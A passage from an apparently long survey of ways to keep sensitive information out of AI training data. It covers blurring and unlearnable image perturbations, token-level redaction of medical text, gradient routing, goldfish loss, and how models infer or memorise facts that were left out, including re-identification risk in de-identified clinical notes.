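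This only works if the person is on the list and someone has other pictures of them. McPherson and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a social network, which already has clear photographs of its users. Once a neural network has identified the person, anyone can also use such photographs to see what the face looks like, although they won't show anything new on the day, such as a bruise. A solid box over the face would remove the facial clues, but not those from clothing or surroundings.

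### Learning from blurred pictures and a few clean ones

An image generator can't learn fine detail from a blurred collection alone, but even a few dozen clean pictures can make a large difference. In their work on random masks, Bora and colleagues used the condition that only one clean collection could have produced the damaged one. *SFBD-OMNI* (Lu, Yu and Lo, 2025) applies this condition to other kinds of damage. Gaussian noise also meets it, but blur and conversion to greyscale don't. For example, a million grey portraits show the shapes of faces, but many different colourings would produce the same grey portraits.

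Clean examples help choose between these possibilities. SFBD-OMNI adapts Lu, Wu and Yu's method for noisy pictures, which repeatedly restores the damaged collection and trains on the results. SFBD-OMNI starts from 50 clean pictures and, for blur and greyscale, gives them a fixed weight of 20% in every later round.

In theory, this looks among all the collections that fit the damaged data for the one closest to the clean examples. Lu and colleagues compared it with EMDiffusion, an earlier method that also started from 50 clean pictures but didn't keep using them. The table shows FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better.

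| Damage | Dataset | EMDiffusion | SFBD-OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pixels hidden at random | CIFAR-10 | 21.08 | 21.31 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | 86.47 | 10.81 |
| Greyscale | CIFAR-10 | 115.11 | 32.61 |
| Greyscale | CelebA (faces) | 59.04 | 11.85 |
| Blur, standard deviation two pixels | CelebA (faces) | 91.89 | 11.60 |

A version that gradually replaced the restored pictures lowered the score for blurred faces to 10.28. For both blur and greyscale, results were much worse when later rounds gave the clean pictures no weight. With noise, the method needed the clean pictures only at the start.

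A model may learn poorly from damaged pictures even when they are sufficient in theory. On noisy CIFAR-10, SFBD-OMNI reached an FID (lower is better) of 80.37 without any clean pictures and 10.81 with 50 clean pictures. But the consistency training by Daras and colleagues reached 11.93 at the same noise level without clean pictures, so 80.37 isn't a limit on what models can learn from noisy pictures.

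The scores for blurred faces are evidence that 50 sharp faces and a large number of blurred ones can teach a model to draw convincing sharp faces. They don't show that the method recovered anyone's true features. It produced its test pictures by restoring blurred portraits, but FID compares whole collections of pictures rather than each face with its original. On satellite pictures and medical scans with other kinds of damage, the results still contained visible artefacts, and Lu and colleagues think results good enough for practical use may require specialist knowledge of the subject.

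### Pictures that look normal but teach a model little

People who post their photographs or art online usually want them to look good, so they can't blur them heavily. Researchers have therefore tried to make changes that people can't see but stop a model from learning from the images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) did this by giving the network an easier way to predict the label.

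If a network already gives a training picture's correct label a probability close to 1, the loss is close to zero and the picture hardly changes the network's parameters. Huang and colleagues therefore added a faint pattern to each training picture that made its label easy to predict. The network learned to predict the label from the pattern instead of from the object in the picture, so it failed on ordinary pictures, which didn't have the pattern.

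To find these patterns, the researchers alternated between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the patterns to lower its loss further. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. They made either a separate pattern for each picture or one pattern shared by all the pictures in a class.

| Dataset | Clean pictures | Different pattern for each picture | Same pattern for each class |
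|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 95% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71% | 14.8% | 4.0% |
| SVHN (house-number digits, 10 classes) | 96% | 8.2% | 9.1% |

Random noise of the same strength had little effect when it differed between pictures. When Huang and colleagues gave every picture in a class the same random pattern, that pattern became a shortcut too. But unlike the specially designed patterns, which worked from the start of training, these random ones let the network learn something useful early on, so anyone could get around them by stopping after about 15 passes through the data.

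For someone who owns only some of the pictures in a training set, this protection is roughly equivalent to deleting them. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, a network trained on the full set reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 84.30% for training on the clean 20% alone. The network learned very little from the altered pictures, but it could still learn to classify images from the clean ones.

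Altering every picture of one class is more effective. In one test, researchers altered only the pictures of birds, and the network failed to recognise birds but still recognised the other nine classes. This could protect a subject if one owner controlled every picture of it, but other people have plenty of unaltered pictures of most subjects.

Altering a person's photographs can make a network much worse at naming them without preventing it from learning to compare faces. Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a collection and trained a network to name everyone in it. The network recognised unaltered photographs of the 50 protected people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two unaltered photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the other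 10,525 people. Anyone with one clear, named photograph of a protected person could therefore use the network to find them in other photographs.

### Why the protection wears off

The patterns have to be faint, which makes them easy to disrupt. In tests by Huang and colleagues, common ways of varying pictures during training raised accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 from about 20% to as much as 58.5%. Adversarial training raised it to 79%, even with slightly stronger patterns. This method slightly changes each picture to increase the network's loss, so the network learns not to rely on faint patterns.

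Compression can also remove the shortcut while leaving most of the picture intact. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) used it to counter this kind of protection in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, cited in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025). *Shield* reports that JPEG compression also removes faint patterns designed to fool an already trained network. A network can recognise most objects without the finest detail, so discarding that detail may remove much of the protection with little loss of accuracy.

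Defenders have responded by designing patterns that survive particular countermeasures. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes patterns designed to withstand adversarial training. The program that creates them searches for changes that keep the loss low even after another program alters the picture to raise it. This makes the shortcut harder to disrupt, but the defender has to predict how someone will train on the picture.

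Glaze, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released for artists in 2023, makes small changes to a painting so that an image generator's internal description of it resembles a different style. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on the altered paintings to imitate the artist should get the wrong style. Hönig and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* and found that ordinary image processing could largely undo their protection.

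Timing favours the model developer. An artist has to choose the protection before posting a picture and can't change copies that others have already downloaded, while a developer can wait for a better countermeasure and then apply it to all the old copies.

A mathematical guarantee could in principle protect against future methods, but current guarantees are narrow. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) describes a way to calculate an upper limit on how accurately a network trained on altered pictures can classify clean ones. The limit holds with a chosen probability, and only for networks whose parameters lie within a particular range. Adversarial training, which is already known to weaken the protection, could produce parameters outside that range, so the guarantee may not cover it.

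## Hiding sensitive words inside the documents that are kept

A program can hide the name of a drug in a text and leave every other word unchanged, whereas blurring a picture weakens all its fine detail, sensitive or not. Rathi and Radford ran the most direct test of this kind of redaction in pretraining. Their models learned much less medicine when the researchers hid individual medical words than when they deleted whole medical documents. However, the method depends on marking the right words, and it only slows down someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

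### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, out of a model. They couldn't train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related field. They counted symptoms, treatments, viruses and human physiology as medicine, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics.

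They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Before training, a classifier marked the medical tokens in the corpus.

The classifier needed examples of marked text to learn from. To produce them, the researchers ran documents through Gemma 2 9B, an existing Google language model, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They found 600 that responded to medical subjects. Their program marked a token if at least two of these features were far more active than usual, then spread the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Spreading the mark matters because in a phrase such as "insert the catheter", only the last word is obviously medical.

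Running such a large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a smaller classifier to imitate the marks. The classifier reads the text in both directions, since the words on either side can show whether "virus" means influenza or a computer virus. It disagreed with the original marks on about 11% of tokens.

### One sentence, three treatments

Suppose a travel diary contains the sentence "On the third day Ana caught malaria, so we gave her artemether and waited for the rain to stop." The classifier marks "malaria" and the malaria drug "artemether".

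Document deletion keeps or removes each document as a whole. A classifier that judges whole documents would probably keep a diary that is mostly about walking, so the model would train on the full sentence, including the link between malaria and artemether. If the sentence came from a medical handbook, the classifier would remove the entire handbook, including the remark about the rain.

Loss masking leaves the sentence intact but doesn't penalize the model for mispredicting the marked words. The model reads "On the third day Ana caught" and predicts the next word as usual, but the training program ignores how well it predicted "malaria". The model is still trained to predict "so we gave her" after reading "malaria", and "waited for the rain to stop" after reading both medical words. It doesn't learn to produce the word "artemether" from this sentence, but it can learn that people catch malaria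 and that others respond by giving them something.

Removal replaces each marked word with a placeholder and switches off the penalty there too. The model reads "On the third day Ana caught ████, so we gave her ████ and waited for the rain to stop." It can still learn from the rest of the sentence, but it may be able to infer something about the hidden words from their context. Heavily redacted passages, however, stop making sense.

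*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes loss masking for nearly the opposite purpose, which is to help a model understand risky text without learning to write it. The model still learns to understand the risky words because doing so helps it predict the harmless words that come after them. Masking should therefore work less well than removal for a developer who wants the model not to understand the subject.

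### What the models lost

The table shows how much fine-tuning on medical papers the largest models needed before they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The amounts are multiples of what a model needed after RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model until medical text produces random internal activity.

| Treatment | Medical words the model reads | Medical words it learns to predict | Fine-tuning needed (RMU = 1) |
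|---|---|---|---|
| Document deletion | Those in documents the classifier keeps | Those in documents the classifier keeps | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | All | Those the classifier misses | 3 |
| Removal | Those the classifier misses | Those the classifier misses | 13 |

Removal was therefore about nine times as robust as document deletion and four times as robust as loss masking. Its advantage appears far larger when measured by compute slowdown, at more than 7,000-fold compared with about 30-fold.

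There are three reasons not to take the figure of 7,000 too literally. First, loss falls slowly as computing grows, so a moderate rise in loss counts as an enormous slowdown. If ten times the computing lowered the loss by 10%, for example, a loss 17% above the unfiltered model's would count as a slowdown of 30, and a loss 50% above it would count as 7,000. Second, the figure seems to be an extrapolation. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, as is usual in such experiments, the smallest model used about a 900th of the largest one's computing, so there was no unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest one's computing to compare with. Third, Rathi and Radford removed unrelated tokens from the medical test papers, so the test concentrated on the kind of words that the classifier had hidden.

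Exams don't have these problems. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, the largest models scored close to chance after either deletion or redaction, so it's hard to tell the methods apart. Redaction still led to lower scores than deletion on the US exam and on a third set of medical questions. Biology scores fell slightly after redaction, and scores in other subjects barely changed.

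The difference is easier to see in the models' written answers to common health questions. Another language model judged the answers correct roughly 10 to 20 times less often after redaction than without filtering. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained after document deletion wrote about the related topics of food poisoning and undercooked meat. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media", and the one trained with removal described cells dividing. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, because they had not learned that "cold" is also the name of an illness.

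### Why fragments matter

Medical words appear in far more documents than just the medical ones. The token classifier found no medical tokens in only about 23% of the documents. In 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, and the remaining 40% had some medical tokens but no more than a tenth. The document classifier marked 18% of all the documents for deletion, and about half of the tokens in those weren't medical.

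Deletion therefore discarded about as much harmless text as medical text and still left medical words in at least 70% of the documents it kept. Redaction can hide those words and keep the text around them. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss on medical text, redaction consistently damaged the models' predictions of biology papers less than deletion did.

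Alec Radford, first author of *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, had already seen how much a model can learn from fragments. That paper introduced the language model GPT-2, whose training documents were in English, though a few contained short passages of French. In one, the writer admits he is not the cleverest man in the world and adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that removes French documents would keep that page, because nearly all of it is English. GPT-2 still learned some basic French, which people could get it to produce with a suitable prompt.

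### Missing marks and excess marks

Rathi and Radford tested how much marking errors matter by flipping the classifier's marks at random, which exposed some medical words and hid some harmless ones. The first few errors weakened the effect sharply, and further errors made less difference. If a corpus mentions artemether 1,000 times and the classifier misses a random 10% of the mentions, the model still trains on 100 of them.

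Starting late has a similar effect, because everything the model reads before then is unmarked. Loss masking that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as masking from the start.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by marking every word that might be medical. This hides nearly all of the medical content and a lot of harmless text, but a large model may still learn enough from the harmless text that remains. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that heavier marking gave a better trade-off between loss on medical text and loss on other text as the models grew. But it also made the models worse at everything, so a developer would have to spend more on training to make up for the classifier's errors.

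Training the classifier on coarser labels, for whole sentences or documents instead of individual tokens, made it only slightly worse at finding medical words. Token classifiers could also outperform a weaker "teacher" classifier that had labelled their training data, much as GPT-4 outperformed its weak teacher, but classifiers for whole documents did worse than their teachers.

### Recognising the hidden subject

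Models trained on redacted text can still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity and found that it could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But models trained on redacted text were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The researchers think the models mainly separate words they have trained on from words they haven't, which takes no medical knowledge.

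Removing sensitive words could help a developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous questions. The researchers fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained after document deletion refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

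### A replication with smaller gains

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison between document deletion and removal with their own models. They also tested a third method, suppression, which starts with document deletion. After every 50 training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the deleted documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table gives the fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model, in millions of tokens.

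| Parameters | Document deletion | Removal of medical tokens | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Hiding sensitive words beat deleting whole documents at every model size, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2, compared with about nine in the original study. The original models were larger, which may explain part of the difference. The amount of text hidden also matters. Glarou and Jaggi deleted documents that made up 20% of the corpus, but hid only 15% of tokens for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest.

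The results also raise some doubt about how precisely redaction separates medicine from biology. At the largest size, the loss on answers to medical questions rose by 1.27 after deletion and by 3.04 after removal. For biology questions, it rose by 0.44 and 1.01. Both increases were more than twice as large after removal, so on this measure removal seems to have the same effect as deletion, but stronger.

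Suppression required far more retraining than either of the other methods, although removal had caught up with suppression on medical exam questions by the end of fine-tuning. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. Anyone who can fine-tune the model and has a modest collection of medical papers can reach the unfiltered model's loss.

### Larger models and the examples that slip through

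Rathi and Radford worry that filtering could stop improving with scale. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the classifier misses, or from a few that a search tool adds to its prompt.

So far, the trend has continued in somewhat larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that deleting a subject's documents limited larger models more than smaller ones. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can do from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject, which requires documents about it.

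Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, are less optimistic. They trained models on written chess games and used loss masking on every reply to check, so the replies stayed in the text but the models were not trained to predict them. When its king was in check, a masked model with 64 million parameters gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the attack, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But when there were at least two legal replies, the one it ranked highest matched the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance. The masked model had learned to judge moves from the rest of the game and mainly lacked the rule about check.

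Deleting the examples also left much of this skill intact. Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games with no checks, and these models ranked the legal replies to a first check almost as well as normally trained models did.

The researchers also derived a formula for how much missed marks matter. Let *f* be the share of examples that escape masking, and τ what the rest of the data teaches about the skill, as a fraction of what the skill's own examples teach. Compared with a normally trained model at the same general level, masking multiplies the odds of a legal reply by

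(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ).

In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later on. Early on, missing 3% of the examples raises the odds only slightly, from 13% to 16% of the normal model's. Later, it roughly triples them, from 1.5% to 4.4%. So masking becomes more effective as a model improves, as Rathi and Radford found, but each missed example also weakens it more. The formula worked well for this chess rule and for the capitals of countries, but less well for six other skills without further adjustment.

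Marosi and Antal mainly object that progress on everything else makes a withheld skill easier to restore. When they resumed training on replies to check, their most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the data an untrained model would need, or 3% to 7.5% including the steps used to restart training. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one. The models had therefore learned something specific to the real rule, not just how to learn quickly.

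They found the same pattern in models with 7 billion parameters. One model was trained on a corpus from which they had deleted 97% of the material about the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When training resumed on the full corpus, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

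In two others, Marosi and Antal masked the name of a country's capital wherever it closely followed the name of the country. When they removed the masks late in training, the models learned the capitals with 1.1% and 1.8% of the data needed to learn them from scratch. One of them needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the true list. Loss masking may therefore not be a reliable way to hide facts. The models could still read the names together, and when the capital came first, they could still learn to predict the country from it.

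These experiments tested masking and deletion, but not removal. Removal would also have kept the hidden words out of the model's input, which might have left the models less to build on. Marosi and Antal also found a clear advantage in withholding a skill from the start. Their chess models needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn a withheld skill as to relearn one that the researchers had trained and then removed.

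### Gradient routing

Gradient routing offers a different answer to imperfect marking. Instead of keeping sensitive examples out of training, the developer confines what the model learns from them to one part of the network and later deletes that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works as follows:

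1. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the sensitive subject.
2. Examples marked as sensitive change only the reserved part.
3. Examples marked as harmless train the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off.
4. Uncertain examples train the whole network as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

This can work even when the classifier misses some sensitive examples. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in the subject, unmarked examples of it mostly change the reserved part too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the sensitive subject. When they left some of the Spanish unmarked, ordinary filtering quickly lost its effect, while their method weakened more slowly. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, although the largest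 model in this test had only 64 million parameters.

They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For a given level of other knowledge, their method removed more biology than deleting articles did, but it slowed general learning by 6%. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after deleting the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment.

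Roland and colleagues built a later version that adds a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. They labelled only half of their training data and measured how much ordinary training it would take to match each model on the subjects they wanted to remove. Matching the model trained with ordinary filtering took 85% of a full training run, so the missing labels had removed most of filtering's effect. Matching the model with removable modules took 60%. The modules also let a developer keep a subject for some users, since one training run can produce versions with and without it.

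Both groups labelled whole articles or batches of text rather than individual words. Their labels would therefore probably miss a malaria drug mentioned in a travel diary, as document deletion would. The method would then work only if the model still stored what it learned from the diary's medical words in the removable part.

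## How language models infer facts that were left out

A redaction program can hide every mention of a fact and still leave sentences that imply it. In experiments, language models have worked out a missing fact by combining thousands of such sentences. They did this best when the remaining text was enough to determine the fact and earlier training helped them interpret that text. No model can infer a name or number that nothing else in its data depends on.

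### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between an unnamed city, "City 50337", and well-known cities, such as that it was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. When they later asked the model which city this was, it could answer "Paris".

No training example identifies the city as Paris. Halifax in Canada is about as far from Sydney as Paris is, so the distance to Sydney isn't enough to identify the city. But Johannesburg is about 8,700 kilometres from Paris and 12,100 from Halifax, so the distance to Johannesburg rules Halifax out. Two distances usually leave two possible points on the globe, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of Paris, because a short distance would nearly have revealed the answer.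 They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures from its pretraining.

The distances determine a location but not a name. The name came from GPT-3.5's pretraining data, which included a great deal of text about Paris. Treating "City 50337" as a place at that location lowers the loss on thousands of examples at once. A model that does so can also use everything else it learned about Paris, including its country and what people eat there.

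Treutlein and colleagues trained ten models, each on five hidden cities with about 5,000 examples per city. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a typical food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

The models answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. A developer therefore can't show that redacted text is safe just by putting some of it in a model's prompt and asking for the hidden fact, because a model trained on all of it may learn more.

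### Where inference failed

The same study included four harder or more abstract tasks, with mixed results. In one, the models saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. They could often write out a simple definition such as *x* + 14, but struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In another, each example came from one of two unnamed functions. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.

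In a third task, models trained on single flips of a biased coin had to identify its bias, which required averaging across flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models often chose the wrong answer, but the probabilities they assigned to the two answers let researchers identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had trained on.

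The researchers gave four tasks to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. They concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to infer dangerous facts in this way, because that would take much more complex reasoning than the tasks did. Models have improved a lot since then, and they now routinely reason in writing before they answer, which the tests didn't allow. But the tests also made inference easier than in pretraining, because every training example was a clue. In a web corpus, the clues would be scattered among billions of irrelevant sentences.

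Later work suggests that models can combine clues without relying much on prior knowledge of the subject. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) used a simulated city, so pretraining couldn't have included a map of it. Models trained on distances and directions between some pairs of places could infer how other pairs were related. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about examples they see later. A model may therefore be able to combine a clue from its pretraining data with one from its fine-tuning data.

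### Altered copies of the same text

A model can also get a missing fact from another version of the same document. News articles, contracts and medical notes often exist in many versions that differ by a few words. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such near-copies add to memorisation of the original.

Researchers wrote passages of 100 tokens, added each to the training data along with several altered copies, and continued training a model on the result. They then tested how reliably the model's probabilities distinguished these passages from similar ones it had never seen, and worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect. The table gives the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

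| How the copy differs from the original | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10% of tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Chunks reordered, so that 10% of token pairs swap order | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
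| Half of the tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced therefore add more than one exact copy does. Three other models gave similar results for replaced tokens.

Paraphrases added surprisingly little to memorisation, given that they keep the meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept more of the original wording than Llama's, which probably explains most of the difference in their effects. Rewriting a document in new words therefore protects its text from memorisation better than replacing scattered words does, though the model may still learn every fact from a paraphrase.

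Near-copies are common even after cleaning. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a web corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, for near-copies of passages that still appeared about 1,000 times. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French villages that differ only in the name and a few details. Deleting every repeated run of 50 tokens, a common further step, would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each passage within 20 edits.

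These experiments always included one intact copy of each passage. They show how altered copies strengthen a model's memory of the original, but not whether a model could memorize the original from altered copies alone.

### Completing a passage that developers deleted

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether models can complete passages that were deleted from their training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish correctly when given the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

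When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. They found near-copies in the data for every completed passage they looked up. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of the passages that models still completed were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. Deletion can therefore protect a record, but only if it also covers near-copies.

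The researchers also tried to teach a model a text using only damaged copies. They took recent passages of about 250 tokens, such as part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 copies of each. In one version of the experiment, they replaced a random half of the tokens in every copy with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters then reproduced a passage word for word, because the errors cancelled out across the copies, as they did with random labels.

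Randomly changing capital letters also failed to hide the text, even though it gives the model quite different tokens. Short excerpts protected it better, and the models mostly failed to reconstruct the passage when each copy contained only 25 consecutive tokens of it, surrounded by random ones. Larger models were generally better than smaller ones at reconstructing the passage from the same damaged copies.

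### The goldfish loss

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), Hans, Wen and colleagues proposed a way to prevent copying without changing the text. Their goldfish loss is a form of loss masking in which the model reads every token but isn't trained to predict a fixed subset of them, typically one in three or four, chosen regardless of subject.

When the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess each of the missing tokens. One wrong guess usually sends the rest of the text in another direction. Suppose a model predicts memorised tokens correctly 99.9% of the time and guesses the others correctly 95% of the time. If training skipped every third token, the chance of reciting 256 tokens without a mistake is

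0.999^(256 × 2/3) × 0.95^(256 × 1/3) ≈ 1%,

compared with 77% if training had skipped none. For 16 tokens, the chance only falls from 98% to 75%. The goldfish loss is therefore much better at protecting a page of a novel than a telephone number.

In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 Wikipedia articles, 100 times each. The model reproduced 84 of the articles exactly after ordinary training, but none when trained with the goldfish loss, which left one token in four out of the loss calculation.

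The model still learned what the articles were about. Its continuations of the articles scored 75% on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for a model that had never seen the articles. The researchers conclude that the model could still leak paraphrases.

The goldfish loss also preserved general knowledge. The researchers trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. Scores on standard tests did not differ systematically between the goldfish loss and ordinary training. On one set of yes-or-no questions, adding the Wikipedia passages improved the score as much with the goldfish loss as without it. The main drawback was that a model trained with the goldfish loss needed about a third more text to reach the same loss, because it learned from only three quarters of the tokens.

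The method has since worked on larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on passages that appeared up to 128 times. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, the largest model scored above 0.95 on most of them after ordinary training. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4, although training skipped only 2% of the tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the method cut exact copying to about the level for text the models hadn't trained on. Copying rose slightly as the larger model trained, probably because it had already memorised the same Wikipedia pages during pretraining.

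### Why every copy needs the same gaps

The goldfish loss, which skips some tokens during training, fails to protect a passage if it skips different tokens in different copies. Random masks likewise fail to protect a picture if they change on every pass through the data. If training skips a different random quarter of the tokens each time, ten copies are enough to expose practically the whole passage.

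Hans and colleagues avoid this by using the preceding text to determine where the gaps go. A program converts the 13 tokens before each position into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below one quarter, training skips the next token. The same 13 tokens always give the same number, so the gap falls in the same place in every copy, even if one website adds a different headline or advertisement.

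Choosing how many preceding tokens to use when deciding whether to skip a token involves a tradeoff. With only seven, a model might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" ends in "Power", because training would skip that word everywhere the phrase appears. Using more tokens avoids this problem for common phrases, but a small edit then affects more of the passage. With 13, replacing one word in a copy of an article changes the calculation for the next 13 positions, and any token there that training skipped in the original has a three-in-four chance of being included. Thousands of near-copies with different edits could eventually train the model to predict most of the skipped tokens, which is why Liu and colleagues call their experiment with randomly replaced tokens a counter-case to the goldfish loss.

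### Medical notes without names

Under the Safe Harbor rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals can share patients' notes if they first remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, addresses and dates of birth. The notes are still useful for training because they describe symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, but these details also contain clues to who the patient is.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied 222,949 notes from about 170,000 patients of a New York hospital in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026). After a standard program had removed the identifiers, a small language model still predicted a patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It also did better than chance at predicting the month of the note and the patient's neighbourhood, type of insurance and local income level.

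| What the model read | AUC for the patient's neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.50 |
| Only the diagnosis | 0.59 |
| The note without identifiers | 0.78 |
| The full note | 0.83 |

The table shows that removing identifiers barely affects how well a model can predict where a patient lives. Jiang and colleagues infer from the small gap between the last two rows that most of the risk of re-identification comes from text that the rule treats as safe. This goes too far, because a patient's name can identify them outright even if it does little to help a model predict which part of New York they live in.

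Predictions like these can narrow down who a patient is. At best, the researchers picked out the right person for 0.34% of patients, about 1 in 300. Guessing the most common value for each trait would have succeeded for about 1 in 11,000. The researchers assumed that the person trying to identify patients had a complete list of them, which would often be untrue. But someone who knew more about a particular patient could do better, and people with rare conditions may face a much higher risk than the 0.34% average.

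Redaction programs also miss identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a program trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another. Simpler programs that looked names up in a dictionary found 97%.

Leaving identifiers in is far worse if a model memorises the notes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,000 notes that still included names. When they gave it a patient's name and routine details of an appointment, 95.9% of its outputs contained passages from that patient's notes. Its outputs also revealed sensitive diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. About 36% of the copied tokens were template phrases, so the amount of copied text overstates the harm somewhat.

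When given only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the same model revealed diagnoses no better than chance. Names and appointment details seem to have let the model retrieve the rest of the record. Removing them from the training notes should therefore make it much harder to look up a particular person, although this experiment didn't test that. In an older study described by Ronaghi and colleagues, Lehman and colleagues tried simple ways of recovering names and conditions from a model trained on hospital notes and found no meaningful leak.

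Text outside medicine can identify people in the same way. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can link pseudonymous online accounts to real people, or to each other, better than earlier methods. The risk grows with each small detail a person posts. Each detail may fit thousands of people, but together they may fit only one, as with the distances to City 50337.

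### Facts that nothing else implies

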